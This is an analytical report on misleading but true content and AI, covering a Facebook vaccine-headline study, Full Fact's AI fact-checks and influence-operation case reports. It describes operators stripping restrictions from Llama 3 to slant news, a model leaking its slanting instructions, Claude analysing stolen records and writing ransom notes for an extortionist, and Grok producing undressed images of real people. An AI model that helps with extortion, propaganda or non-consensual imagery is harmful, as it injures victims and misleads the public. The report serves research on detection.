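On Facebook in early 2021, news stories that fact-checkers had not flagged probably did much more to put Americans off Covid-19 vaccines than the falsehoods they had flagged. Some of the most influential unflagged stories were accurate reports from mainstream newspapers. People, rather than AI, wrote nearly all of that material. In a recent collection of AI-related fact-checks from the UK, most cases were invented scenes or impersonated politicians, but fact-checkers are far more likely to catch a fake video of the prime minister than a slanted summary of true facts.

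### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published the Facebook study in *Science* in May 2024. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), earlier research had mostly shown that misinformation and vaccine refusal were correlated, not that one caused the other. Allen and her co-authors reasoned that a story can change behaviour on a large scale only if it is persuasive and widely seen, so they measured persuasiveness and exposure separately.

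VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two online experiments that measured persuasion. In the first, 8,603 Americans answered questions about their willingness to get vaccinated before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing one piece of misinformation lowered their intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. Some pieces had much more effect than others, and being false was not enough to make a piece persuasive.

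In the second experiment, 10,122 Americans went through the same procedure with 90 widely shared articles from Facebook. Another group rated how surprising, plausible and familiar the headlines were, which political party they favoured, and whether they suggested the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the last rating consistently predicted a headline's effect. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how harmful the headline made the vaccine sound. Whether the headline came from a mainstream site or a low-quality one also made no significant difference.

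What put people off was therefore often an implied claim, that the vaccine is dangerous.

Allen and her co-authors then used crowd ratings and language software to predict the effect of 13,206 links about the vaccine. These were all the vaccine links that appeared in the first three months of 2021 and had been shared publicly on Facebook more than 100 times. The number of views for each link came from Facebook's data.

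### Effect multiplied by reach

In simplified form, the calculation is:

I = (1/N) × Σ vⱼ × eⱼ

Here vⱼ is the number of views of link j, eⱼ is the predicted change in a viewer's intention to get vaccinated, and N is the number of Facebook users in the US, about 233 million. I is the average change per user, including users who saw none of the links.

Flagged links got 8.7 million views among 233 million users, or about one view for every 27 users. If each view lowered intentions by 1.5 points, the average user's intention would fall by about 0.06 points (8.7/233 × 1.5). The published estimate, which uses a separate prediction for each link, is 0.05 points. *Study*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, gives the figures for both groups.

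| | Flagged links | Unflagged links that implied vaccines were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Effect per view | Larger | Smaller |
| Estimated change in vaccination intentions per Facebook user | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

The unflagged links had about 46 times the effect of the flagged ones. Facebook would have prevented only about 2% of the estimated drop by removing every flagged link before anyone saw it.

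The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune article whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and went on to mention an official investigation. It got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. It would have matched their combined effect by lowering a viewer's intention to get vaccinated by only about 0.2 points.

The Tribune had republished the article from the South Florida Sun Sentinel. The article included a statement that nobody had found a link between the vaccine and the doctor's death, as the public radio station WSHU (2021) reported that March. According to the media-monitoring company NewsWhip, a story about someone dying after a vaccination had been among the most popular vaccine articles on social media on almost half of the days so far that year.

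A veracity detector that checked the Tribune headline would confirm that the doctor, the death and the investigation were real, and return "supported". A system like OMGuard, which compares a headline with its article, would have a better chance of flagging the headline as misleading, because the article included the caveat that the headline left out.

### How far to trust the 46-fold gap

The study compares flagged with unflagged links, which is not quite the same as comparing false with true ones. The flagged group included links that fact-checkers had rated "out-of-context" or a mixture of true and false, so it contained some misleading true content. The unflagged group may have contained falsehoods that no fact-checker had reviewed.

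A headline can also put someone off a vaccine without misleading them. A sober report on a genuine side effect would count as vaccine-sceptical if it made the vaccine sound harmful, but a reader who hesitated because of it might have understood the evidence correctly. The 2.28 points therefore cover both misleading stories and fair reports of risk, and the published totals don't separate them.

Allen and her co-authors attribute the low number of views on flagged links to some combination of a small initial audience and Facebook showing flagged posts to fewer people. Without fact-checking, the links would have spread further and the gap would have been smaller. The study therefore doesn't show that platforms can stop checking for falsehoods.

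The experiments measured people's stated intentions just after they read a headline the researchers showed them, whereas a "view" on Facebook may be a glance while scrolling. ScienceAlert also cautions that intending to get vaccinated isn't the same as doing it, and that the data come from one country.

Other experiments have found weaker effects. de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, reported three experiments in which reading a single piece of true or false vaccine information didn't significantly change willingness to get vaccinated. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes from several experiments that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions. These findings are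 consistent with the Facebook study, because its 1.5-point effect is also small. An effect that size matters only across an enormous audience, and researchers usually need thousands of participants to detect it.

These doubts affect the absolute numbers more than the ratio. If reading a headline in a survey has twice the effect of scrolling past it, both estimates should be halved, but one is still 46 times the other. Repeated exposure is a more serious problem for the ratio. Adding up views gives the tenth alarming story a person sees the same weight as the first, although later stories can't dissuade someone who has already decided against the vaccine. Since people saw far more unflagged stories than flagged ones, correcting for this would probably lower the ratio.

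The data also cover only links. Allen and her co-authors call their estimate of the total harm a lower bound because it leaves out videos, photographs and text posts. But the true ratio could be lower than 46 if false claims about microchips spread mainly through videos and memes.

The estimate that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated if nobody had seen the sceptical content attracted the most attention, but it is the least certain figure. A 2.3-point drop in vaccination intentions among 233 million users is about 5.4 million people, so the estimate assumes that a little over half of the changed intentions would have changed people's decisions. MIT Sloan describes this part of the analysis as exploratory.

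Even if the ratio were ten times too high, unflagged stories would still have had more than four times the effect of flagged ones. Checking stated claims therefore probably missed most of the content that discouraged people from getting the vaccine. It is less clear how much of that content was misleading.

Rand suggests that editors ask whether a headline is likely to give readers an inaccurate impression, as well as whether it is false. Allen suggests that platforms review the accounts with the most followers first. A detector could similarly rank posts by predicted effect multiplied by expected views. Reviewers would then see a mildly misleading headline from a major newspaper before an outrageous lie that 50 people had read. But they would also constantly review accurate reporting by large news organisations, including reporting on real risks.

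### Mainstream articles in misleading company

A true article can also mislead when people use it as evidence for a larger false story. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues (2025) looked for this among the English-language news articles that a panel of more than 1.6 million American users shared on Twitter, now X, between May 2018 and November 2021.

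They illustrate the idea with a later Washington Post headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths." This was true, but it is to be expected once most people are vaccinated, even if the vaccine works well. Suppose a town has 9,000 vaccinated residents, of whom 18 die, and 1,000 unvaccinated residents, of whom 10 die. Vaccinated people account for 64% of the deaths, but their death rate is 0.2%, compared with 1% for unvaccinated residents. The Post later changed the headline.

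Goel and colleagues couldn't read every article to see how people were using it, so they developed an indirect test.

1. They divided news sites into "fake" and reliable, using ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news sites. A fake news site was one that regularly published false content.
2. For each pair of one fake and one reliable article, they counted the users who had shared both. They adjusted for how popular each article was, since two very popular articles will have some sharers in common by chance.
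3. They used software to reduce sentences to a simple pattern of who does what to whom. A sentence claiming that vaccines maim or kill over 100,000 American children a year becomes "vaccine kill people".
4. They collected the patterns that recurred in fake news or appeared in claims that fact-checkers had found false. They then looked for the same patterns in two sets of articles from the same reliable outlets: those that the sharers of fake news disproportionately shared, and those that they didn't.

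The patterns were significantly more common in the first set, even after the researchers accounted for differences in the political leanings of the two sets' audiences. For example, New York Times and Washington Post articles about problems with postal voting were popular with users who shared fake stories containing patterns such as "mail ballot raise risk fraud".

Goel said in Maryland Today's *Study*, a University of Maryland news article, that these users were "leveraging the credibility of these sources" to support their own story. This is plausible, but the data show only what people shared, not why. Someone who distrusts vaccines may share the Post's headline because they believe it proves them right, in which case they would be spreading misinformation rather than disinformation.

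The patterns are also a rough measure. Goel and colleagues point out that a pattern like "vaccines harm people" is neither true nor false by itself. An article that quotes a false claim to rebut it might contain the same pattern as an article that promotes it. A difference between two sets of articles also doesn't show what share of all misleading posts rely on true news, or whether those posts changed anyone's mind.

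The method still offers detectors a signal that isn't in the text. A veracity detector would rate the article accurate, but a system with access to sharing data could detect that it is circulating alongside stories about vaccine deaths. This signal is available only after the article has spread, as with Starbird's method of reading replies to learn how people interpret a rumour. A platform would also have to act on it carefully, because the newspaper may have done nothing wrong.

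People were reusing mainstream news in this way before the pandemic. *Junk News & Information Sharing During the 2019 UK General Election* (2020) examined 22 of the most popular stories from unreliable sites that UK Facebook pages shared during part of the campaign. Nearly all of them spun reporting by established outlets rather than inventing facts. But many distorted or exaggerated that reporting, so a veracity detector might have caught some of them.

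### What carries over to AI

These Facebook and Twitter data all predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The finding about persuasion probably also applies to machine-written text, because a headline's effect depended on how dangerous it made the vaccine sound, not on what kind of site published it. An AI system asked for a more clickable headline could easily turn "Officials find no link between vaccine and doctor's death" into something closer to the Tribune's version.

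Reach is different, because generating text doesn't provide an audience. The Tribune article got its views because it came from a familiar newspaper and Facebook users shared it. If a propagandist used AI to write 1,000 misleading but true posts, and each reached 1,000 people, the posts would get a million views in total, less than 2% of the Tribune article's. To match the article's reach, AI-written half-truths would need to go viral or come from a source that already has a large audience, such as a newspaper that uses AI to write its headlines or a popular chatbot that summarises the news.

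AI-made images and videos can go viral. In the UK collection, which Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues analysed for the fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, 22 of the 112 items had at least a million recorded views. The most viewed, an AI-generated picture of a protest in Turkey, had over 11 million views on X.

### Full Fact's AI-related checks

The 112 items come from Full Fact checks and articles, published between January 2025 and March 2026, in which AI may have played a part. They made up 24% of the organisation's fact-checks in that period, which implies a total of about 470. The share would have been 8% if the study had taken place a year earlier.

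The share of Full Fact's work involving AI content rose threefold, but this doesn't show that AI content online rose by the same amount. The charity chooses what to check, its staff may have become more alert to AI, and the count includes many suspected cases. Even so, the increase is too large to dismiss as a change in the charity's habits.

Of the 112 items, 66 were videos and 46 were images. Only two featured text from a chatbot. Most fell into two of Wardle's seven types, imposter content and fabricated content, whereas studies of misinformation made without AI usually find a wider range. More than half (58) misrepresented what prominent politicians had done or thought. A typical video imitated Keir Starmer's voice to announce that the government would fine people for heating their homes after 9pm, or limit everyone to two flights a year. Many of these videos followed almost the same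 template, which suggests that one group made them or that several groups copied each other.

A veracity detector should be able to catch most of these kinds of falsehood, since an announcement of a new fine is a explicit claim and the government can confirm that it never made it. The collection therefore appears to count against the hypothesis that generative AI is especially suited to producing true but misleading content. But it contains almost no text, so it barely covers the summaries and rewritten articles in which the experiments on language models found slant.

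### The harm-risk model

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also estimated which items could cause harm. They define harm as a verifiable injury to the interests of a person, a group or society, so a false belief or a moment of anger doesn't count by itself. Fact-checkers answered a series of questions using 14 points of evidence, such as audience size and whether similar claims had circulated before.

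1. Does the claim give people a substantially false understanding, or is it wrong only in some minor way?
2. If people acted on it, could their actions cause one of the harms on the model's list?
3. Do enough people believe it for that to happen?
4. Are those people able and motivated to act?

An item that fails at any step counts as having little or no potential for specific harm. The table shows where the 112 items ended up.

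| Result | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong only in a minor way | 17 | A generated picture of Nicolás Maduro in US custody, when he really was |
| Acting on it would have little consequence | 19 | A sports car that supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires |
| Too few people believed it | 24 | A cruise ship dumping sewage, which most commenters recognised as fake |
| Believers couldn't or wouldn't act | 6 | A video of Hurricane Melissa, believed mostly by people outside its path |
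| Potential for specific harm | 46 | Masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital |

The 46 items in the last row are 41.1% of the total. Separately, the researchers judged that 94 items, or 83.9%, gave people a substantially false or misleading understanding. The remaining 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. The first row lists 17 such items, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

Both percentages apply only to this collection, not to AI content in general. Nearly all of the items were included because Full Fact had already found something wrong with them, so it isn't surprising that most were false or misleading. The 41.1% refers to potential harm, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues say that proving actual harm would take further research. For instance, they judged that a fake image of a survivor of the Bondi Beach shooting could have led to abuse serious enough to damage his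 health, but found no evidence that it had. Doctoral researchers who independently tested the model warned that such complex judgements could be inconsistent, so the team reviewed its fact-checkers' answers.

The model complements the Facebook study, in which Allen and her co-authors showed that persuasive content does little damage if few people see it. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that most of the items with a million views or more had little or no potential for specific harm. Some contained only minor errors, some concerned inconsequential topics, and for others, the people who believed them had no ability or motivation to act harmfully. A platform that ranked posts by views alone would waste much of its reviewers' time on posts unlikely to cause such harm.

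The model's first question is whether a post leaves readers with an inaccurate understanding, which malinformation may not do. If someone posts an ex-partner's real address, readers gain an accurate understanding, so the assessment would end there, although the post could lead to violence. This isn't a fault in a model built to assess false information, but a platform that used it to rank all harmful posts would put doxxing at the bottom.

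It is harder to say how the model would classify a half-truth. Its definition of a substantially misleading claim mentions true elements that are "distorted or out of context", but lists them alongside inaccurate elements that are central to what people understand. The doctor story has no inaccurate elements, so whether a fact-checker rated it as misleading might depend on whether they focused on the impression it left or looked for an error.

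### Real events and generated pictures

Several of the examples that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe mix genuine and generated material, but none is a clear case of misleading true content. Some videos play a synthetic voice over muted real footage. In others, the maker took a real speech by a politician, altered the lip movements and added new words. The footage is used out of context, but the fake audio contains a false claim, so checking that claim would be enough to expose the video.

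The picture of Maduro was fake but the story was true, the reverse of the Lesbos photograph. Similarly, generated images of a knife attack on a train in eastern England matched what witnesses said had happened. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues rated the Maduro and train images as only narrowly inaccurate, because people who believed them would act much as if they had seen authentic pictures.

A provenance check could identify the Maduro picture as AI-made but would find no sign of AI in the Lesbos photograph. A platform that labelled only the AI image would warn people about the less misleading of the two.

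A generated picture of a real event can do harm by changing details that matter. In January 2026 a retired US general shared an AI-altered image of security forces shooting the protester Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, and the post got more than 9 million views. The shooting was real, but people were judging who was to blame from what they could see, so a small change to someone's hands or position could have misled them badly.

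### What fact-check archives leave out

Full Fact's collection can't show how common misleading true content is, because fact-checkers publish only some of what they investigate. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that Full Fact drops some investigations that are inconclusive or find no misinformation. This biases its published work towards claims that are false or misleading, and towards clear-cut cases.

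Half-truths are often hard to judge, so published fact-checks can underrepresent them. Suppose fact-checkers investigate 50 false posts and 50 half-truths. They publish 45 checks of the false posts but only 15 of the half-truths, because in the other 35 cases they can't agree on whether the omission matters. Three-quarters of the published checks would then concern false posts, although the fact-checkers investigated equal numbers of each.

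AI-written half-truths are also hard to find in fact-checkers' data. The researchers found most of the 112 items by searching Full Fact's website for words such as "AI" and "artificial", a method that could find a check only if someone had suspected AI. The most common evidence was a visible or audible glitch, such as a soldier with three hands, which appeared in 68 items. A slanted written summary would not contain this kind of glitch. If a campaign used a language model to rewrite a true news story, a fact-checker would have little reason to mention AI even if they checked the result.

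The bias can then pass into detectors, because developers often use fact-check archives as training data. Choi (2026), in *Angry but Accurate*, combined nine datasets of Covid-19 claims, kept only those marked false or fabricated, and removed duplicates. This left 15,374 claims, which Choi used to find tweets that supported or opposed them. The filter suits a study of how people respond to falsehoods, but it would exclude the story of the doctor's death however many people had seen it. A detector trained on such a collection could score well without ever being given a half-truth.

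Fact-checkers' archives contain misleading true claims when the fact-checkers have a rating for them. PolitiFact's "half true" and "mostly true" ratings cover about 20% of the test claims in PolitiFact-Hidden. Not all of these claims are half-truths in the strict sense, but the share suggests that half-truths are fairly common even among claims that a fact-checker chose to investigate.

### "Missing context" and out-of-context media

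Facebook gave its fact-checking partners a rating, "missing context", for posts that could mislead without containing an outright falsehood. The columnist who objected to a warning on an article about masks had received this rating. In principle, counting these ratings would be a good way to measure how often fact-checkers encounter misleading true content, but the vaccine study combines false, out-of-context and mixed ratings into one flagged group.

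Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate corrections, provides data that doesn't depend on professional fact-checkers. Someone who writes a note about a misleading post can select one or more reasons, including a factual error, an altered image and missing important context. Nicolas Pröllochs studied an early version, then called Birdwatch, and reported in 2022 that users' main reasons for calling posts misleading were factual errors, missing context and unverified claims presented as facts.

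These reasons are opinions, though. "Missing context" is an easy objection to an accurate post from a political opponent, since every post leaves something out. X shows a note publicly only if users who normally disagree find it helpful, which removes many partisan complaints. Counting the reasons given on published notes would therefore be more informative than counting those on all notes, but the result would still depend on which posts people chose to annotate.

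In *AMMeBa*, a large 2024 survey of fact-checks, Nicholas Dufour and colleagues found that AI-generated images had risen sharply as a share of fact-checked images, but that simpler methods, particularly presenting an image in a false context, still made up the majority. Their data end in November 2023, before the AI-related share of Full Fact's checks rose from 8% to 24%, so the balance may have shifted since.

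## Case reports of campaigns, leaks and exposure

In the autumn of 2023, the website DCWeekly published more than 100 AI-written stories a day, most of them rewrites of real news. About once a week it also ran an invented story, usually one that made Ukraine look bad. A detector that checks whether stories are true could have caught the invented ones but would have passed most of the others, even though the site's operators had told the AI to slant them.

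### DCWeekly before and after AI

DCWeekly posed as a Washington news outlet with 17 journalists, none of whom seems to exist. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, traced the site to servers used by John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who fled to Russia in 2016. Until September 2023 it copied articles word for word, mainly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and from The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site. It replaced the outlets' names with its own so crudely that several articles called Jim Hoft, The Gateway Pundit's founder, the founder of DCWeekly.

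On 20 September the copying stopped, and stories began to appear for which searches found no matching text elsewhere. Many used the same pictures as a Fox News story from the same day. One ended with a note saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, treated the switch as a natural experiment. They collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and compared the site before and after. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, they used the busier months before that as the baseline to avoid inflating the result. They can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the number of people running the site.

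Copying an article is quicker than rewriting it, so AI probably raised DCWeekly's output by giving it more sources to use. While the site was copying, it needed articles that already had the right slant, and only a few partisan sites supplied them. AI could add the slant to ordinary Fox News reports and translate Russian state media into English.

Wack and colleagues tested persuasion by showing 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Articles from both periods made people more likely to agree with the author's main point. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and people found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

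This is good evidence that the site's articles didn't get weaker as it published more. It is less useful for judging the effect of rewriting itself, because the site changed its sources along with its method. The survey compared articles copied mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit with rewrites of Fox News and Russian state media, rather than the same articles before and after a rewrite. It also measured agreement rather than error, and a reader may agree with an article because it is right.

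The mix of subjects changed too. Wack and colleagues had software divide each article among 28 topics and calculated its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which they take as a sign of greater variety. But this average measures how mixed each article is, so a site with one article only on football and another only on tax would score zero despite covering two topics.

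Their other measure, which is easier to interpret, is software's average confidence, from 0 to 1, that an article mentioned a given topic. For guns, it rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and for crime, from 0.61 to 0.83. The wars in Ukraine and Israel explain part of this, but a sizeable increase remained after the researchers allowed for them. A site can make a country seem more dangerous by running more true stories about crime, and a detector that analyzes one article at a time cannot identify this pattern.

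### How much of it was true

Nobody has fact-checked the whole site, so the share of its stories that are fabricated is unknown, but investigators have documented very few. Linvill and Warren list 12 fabricated stories on a site that had published over 40,000. Nine of the 12 appeared between the switch to AI and the end of November. At 100 stories a day, the site would have published about 7,200 in that period, or 800 for each documented fabrication.

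Twelve is the minimum number of false stories, because Linvill and Warren identified them by a shared pattern in which a supposed witness appeared in a video on a new account, a site in Africa or the Middle East reported it, and DCWeekly picked it up. Other falsehoods could have reached DCWeekly by different routes, and some probably came in with the articles from RT and The Gateway Pundit.

Wack and colleagues found that the DCWeekly rewrites they could match to an original kept the same facts, people and quotations but often changed the tone. In October 2023 Fox News reported that Republicans blamed Senator John Fetterman for a change to the Senate's dress code. DCWeekly's version added, "It seems like the rules only apply to some and not others." A veracity detector would skip that sentence as an opinion and find support for the rest.

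The operators' instructions are known because the model repeated them in some of its rewrites, fewer than 1% by Linvill and Warren's estimate. The instructions were to favour Republicans, show Democrats and large companies in a bad light, and criticise American support for Ukraine in a cynical tone. Some results were ridiculous. On the first day, the model turned a routine weather report into an attack on Fox's weather channel for profiting from a hurricane.

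The model refused its instructions at least once. According to a note under an article about explosions in Ukraine, the article was neutral and didn't follow the "biased preferences" in the instructions. This is only weak evidence on whether models will slant true facts more readily than they will lie, since most articles had no note and there is no way to tell how often the model ignored its instructions without adding one.

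Many of the rewrites probably misled nobody about their own subject. For example, DCWeekly's report of an execution in Florida had all the same facts as the Fox version. Wack and colleagues think the operators used it to make the site look real. A visitor would wrongly conclude from it that DCWeekly was a newspaper. To catch this deception, a detector would have to examine the site, as Linvill and Warren did when they found that a senior correspondent's portrait belonged to a well-known author.

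The invented stories were a more ordinary problem. In one video, posted on 30 September, a woman who said she had been an intern at Cartier in New York showed a receipt and claimed that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million there. Within a week the Italian site Open had established that the woman was a student and salon manager in St Petersburg. After that, any system that searched for evidence could have labelled the claim "refuted".

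During that first week, though, a system might have returned "not enough information", the same label it would give to a genuine private receipt. Several of DCWeekly's fabrications posed as leaks or insider confessions, a sensible choice because people don't expect to find public records that confirm a leak.

An AI-text classifier would have had mixed results. Linvill and Warren ran DCWeekly's "About Us" page, which was fiction, through GPTZero, and it marked all 17 sentences as machine-written. The same tool should also flag the accurate report of the execution. It couldn't have flagged the copied articles from before September, which people wrote, or the video about Cartier, which featured a real woman.

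### Rewriting operations since DCWeekly

The BBC and Linvill and Warren's research group exposed DCWeekly in December 2023, but this made little difference to the operation, which soon had new sites. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, describes the network that grew out of the operation. Recorded Future calls the network CopyCop and believes that Dougan very likely runs it with support from Russian military intelligence. By September 2025, the network had set up more than 300 sites that year, most of them posing as local news outlets.

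The network used rewritten news and invented stories much as DCWeekly did. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, 29 had only published AI rewrites of other outlets' news. The other six had carried the network's invented stories or appeared on social media. Recorded Future thinks such sites stay dormant, or keep posting rewrites, until the operators need one for an invented story. A veracity detector that sampled articles from the 29 sites would have found little wrong and might have rated the sites as reliable.

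Some of the rewriting was more than padding. Euronews (2025) reported that the network's fake French outlets used AI to spin genuine news and ran it under alarming headlines. But the fabricated stories seem to have attracted more attention. Recorded Future (2024) had earlier found that the network's AI-written articles got little or no amplification on social media, while the fabricated stories regularly drew plenty of engagement from real users.

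CopyCop had also stopped relying on commercial AI services. Dougan complained at a Moscow event in January 2025 that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, and blamed Western bias. The network now probably runs versions of Meta's Llama 3 altered to remove their restrictions. The safeguards in commercial models may therefore have hindered a propagandist who wanted slanted text, but they did not stop the work. Recorded Future suspects that the altered models follow instructions less reliably. One site published a model's reply that included a question about what it was supposed to rewrite.

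Graphika's *Falsos Amigos* describes a simpler Chinese operation, in which 11 web domains and 16 social media accounts passed off articles from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, as the work of independent outlets with names like News Amigo. The operation used AI to summarise the articles or translate them into French, Spanish and Vietnamese. Like CGTN's own coverage, the articles flattered China and portrayed the United States negatively.

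The main deception here was about the source, so the articles count as recontextualised content even where their summaries were accurate. Each article nonetheless ended with a link to the CGTN original, so a detector could have identified the connection by comparing the two pages, without any fact-checking. Hardly anyone saw the articles, and most posts on Facebook got almost no likes or comments.

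False authors can be harder to spot than false outlets. Langmoen reports in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media* that OpenAI said Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent journalists. Dmytro Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, cites OpenAI's count of about 100 articles in at least 20 outlets, including a small Florida weekly. Many described what the war in Iran was costing Americans. Some of those costs were presumably real, and a fact-check of a column that mentioned only those would have found no false claims.

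In this case, a provenance mark did help expose the important deception, which was about who had written the column. OpenAI's checking tool identified the columnist's portrait in the Florida paper as an image made with OpenAI's software. An editor who had run that check before publication would have had good reason to call the author.

A Russia-linked operation set up a fake research institute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes that the institute's website listed real experts who had never agreed to appear there, including some of the Council's own. OpenAI found that the operation used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the institute's articles, so an AI-text classifier might have flagged the posts but not the articles.

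### Chuck Schumer's real words

On 17 October 2025, in the third week of a US government shutdown, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a 30-second advertisement in which the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, grins and repeats, "Every day gets better for us." NOTUS reported that the quotation is real. Schumer had said it a week earlier in a print interview with the news outlet Punchbowl. WBUR (2025) noted that no footage of him saying it existed, so the committee used AI to generate the video.

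The committee defended the advertisement by saying "these are Chuck Schumer's own words", according to an Associated Press story that the blog dusiznies (2025) reposted. The words are his, but in the interview he went on to explain that Democrats had prepared for the shutdown and had planned to make health care the central issue. The advertisement leaves this out and shows real footage of service members queuing at a food bank. A viewer could easily conclude that Schumer was enjoying their hardship, which he hadn't said.

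A transcript of the advertisement would pass a veracity check because Punchbowl published the quotation. But a system that treated the footage as a claim about what happened could return "refuted", because Schumer never said the words on camera. Newsday (2025) described the advertisement roughly as a false depiction of him saying something he did say.

Software that detects synthetic video would correctly flag this advertisement, but it would hardly be needed, because viewers could see from a small "AI generated" tag in the corner that the picture was artificial. The tag may have led some viewers to doubt a genuine quotation, and it did not show that the rest of the answer was missing. If the committee had printed the same six words over a photograph of Schumer, it would have omitted just as much of his answer without using any AI that software could detect.

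The advertisement closes with an AI-made close-up of Schumer smiling broadly. A print interview has no facial expression, so the committee had to invent one, and it chose one that suggests pleasure. The smile slants the interview much as the word "just" slants an insurance summary that describes a cost as "just" $8,900. Anyone who turns text into video has to make such choices, even with honest intentions.

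Open use of AI is common in political persuasion elsewhere. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study with the same title as Wack and colleagues' paper, looked at Taiwan and India. It found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks, and that they wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them. A rule requiring AI labels would barely affect such creators, because their use of AI is already obvious.

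### Stolen files and anonymous accounts

In the cases so far, AI produced something for the public to read or watch. In cases of malinformation in the strict sense, it has mainly helped people find and use true information.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a criminal who used its Claude model to steal and exploit data from at least 17 organisations. The Hacker News (2025) lists healthcare, emergency services, government and religious institutions among the targets. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen files instead of locking the victims out of them, which is the usual ransomware method. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the files included medical and financial records, and that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), Claude analysed the stolen financial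 data to decide how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes.

The threat worked only because the records were genuine. A hospital has no reason to pay to suppress patient files that it can show are fake. A veracity detector with access to the files would only confirm that they are real. An AI-text classifier could flag the ransom note, but the victim already knows it is from a criminal. The note states the motive plainly, which is rare, but only the victim sees it. If the victim pays and the criminal keeps quiet, nothing reaches a platform where a detector might be running.

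Unpublished records aren't yet malinformation, since the definition requires someone to share them, but the harm starts earlier. AI made a large pile of stolen documents useful to one person, who would otherwise have needed time or accomplices to read them. Detectors that check published content would miss that step, but Anthropic could detect it because the criminal was using its service.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) found that language models could link pseudonymous accounts to real identities at scale, and more successfully than older methods. The researchers advise anyone who keeps posting under the same username to assume that someone could identify them, and warn that each small detail they reveal adds to the risk. The researchers also doubt that AI companies can reliably block this misuse, because the requests look harmless.

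This study shows what is possible but does not document actual attacks. If someone used a model to unmask, for example, a nurse who writes anonymously about her hospital, the post might contain only her name and the name of her account. Both would be correct, and a fact-checking system would probably find no evidence about the link between them. The post also would not need to contain any machine-written text.

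Two Vanderbilt University professors examined leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. According to Reporter Post's *China’s Use of AI in Propaganda Campaigns Raises Global Alarm*, the documents revealed that AI had helped to compile detailed profiles of US lawmakers. A profile in a company's files isn't malinformation, though it could be used to create some. The public knows about the profiles only because of a leak that embarrassed GoLaxy, and a detector that suppressed leaks of private company documents would have suppressed this one.

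### Grok's altered photographs

In early 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed. The images were targeted and harmful, and most were made from genuine pictures that the victim or a friend had posted, but they are not malinformation because what they showed was fabricated.

The distinction matters more to anyone choosing a detector than to the victims. A provenance mark or a classifier for synthetic images could in principle have caught these pictures, but would miss an authentic intimate photograph that an ex-partner posted.

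Proving such an image fake also does little to help the person in it, because it can still humiliate them when viewers know it is fake. Many of these images were obviously fake, since users asked Grok for them in public replies. Software that labelled them "AI-generated" would have been accurate every time but would have protected almost nobody, while blocking the requests would have done far more.

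### The cases and the three questions

The table shows the likely result from a reasonably good detector of each kind. Only GPTZero's verdict on one page of DCWeekly and OpenAI's check of the columnist's portrait are actual test results. The rest are inferences from how the detectors work.

| Case | Are the claims false? | Did a machine make it? | Does the sharer mean harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCWeekly and CopyCop: rewrites of real news | Passes most of them, since the facts match the originals | Flags plain and slanted rewrites alike | Visible mainly where the model repeated its instructions |
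| DCWeekly: invented stories | Catches them once evidence turns up | May flag the article but misses filmed witnesses | Partly visible in the pattern of accounts and sites |
| Falsos Amigos: CGTN articles under other names | Passes accurate summaries unless it also checks the source | Flags them | Hard to infer from a single summary |
| Iranian columns under invented names | Passes columns that stick to real costs | Catches the author's portrait | Hard to infer from a column |
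| Schumer advertisement | Passes the quotation; catches the footage if it checks that too | Catches it, as does the tag in the corner | Plainly an attack, but so are most campaign advertisements |
| Extortion with stolen records | Confirms the records or finds no evidence | Flags the ransom note only | Plain from the note, which only the victim sees |
| Unmasking an anonymous writer | Confirms the link or finds no evidence | Nothing to flag if a person writes the post | Depends on the wording and on past harassment |
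| Grok's altered photographs | Catches them, with little benefit to the victim | Catches them if the mark survives | Sometimes plain from the request |

The middle column has the most successes, partly because all the cases involve AI.

### Campaigns that nobody exposed

Nobody can tell from such cases how common they are, because DCWeekly is only one site and there is no count of all the sites that rewrite news with AI, honestly or not.

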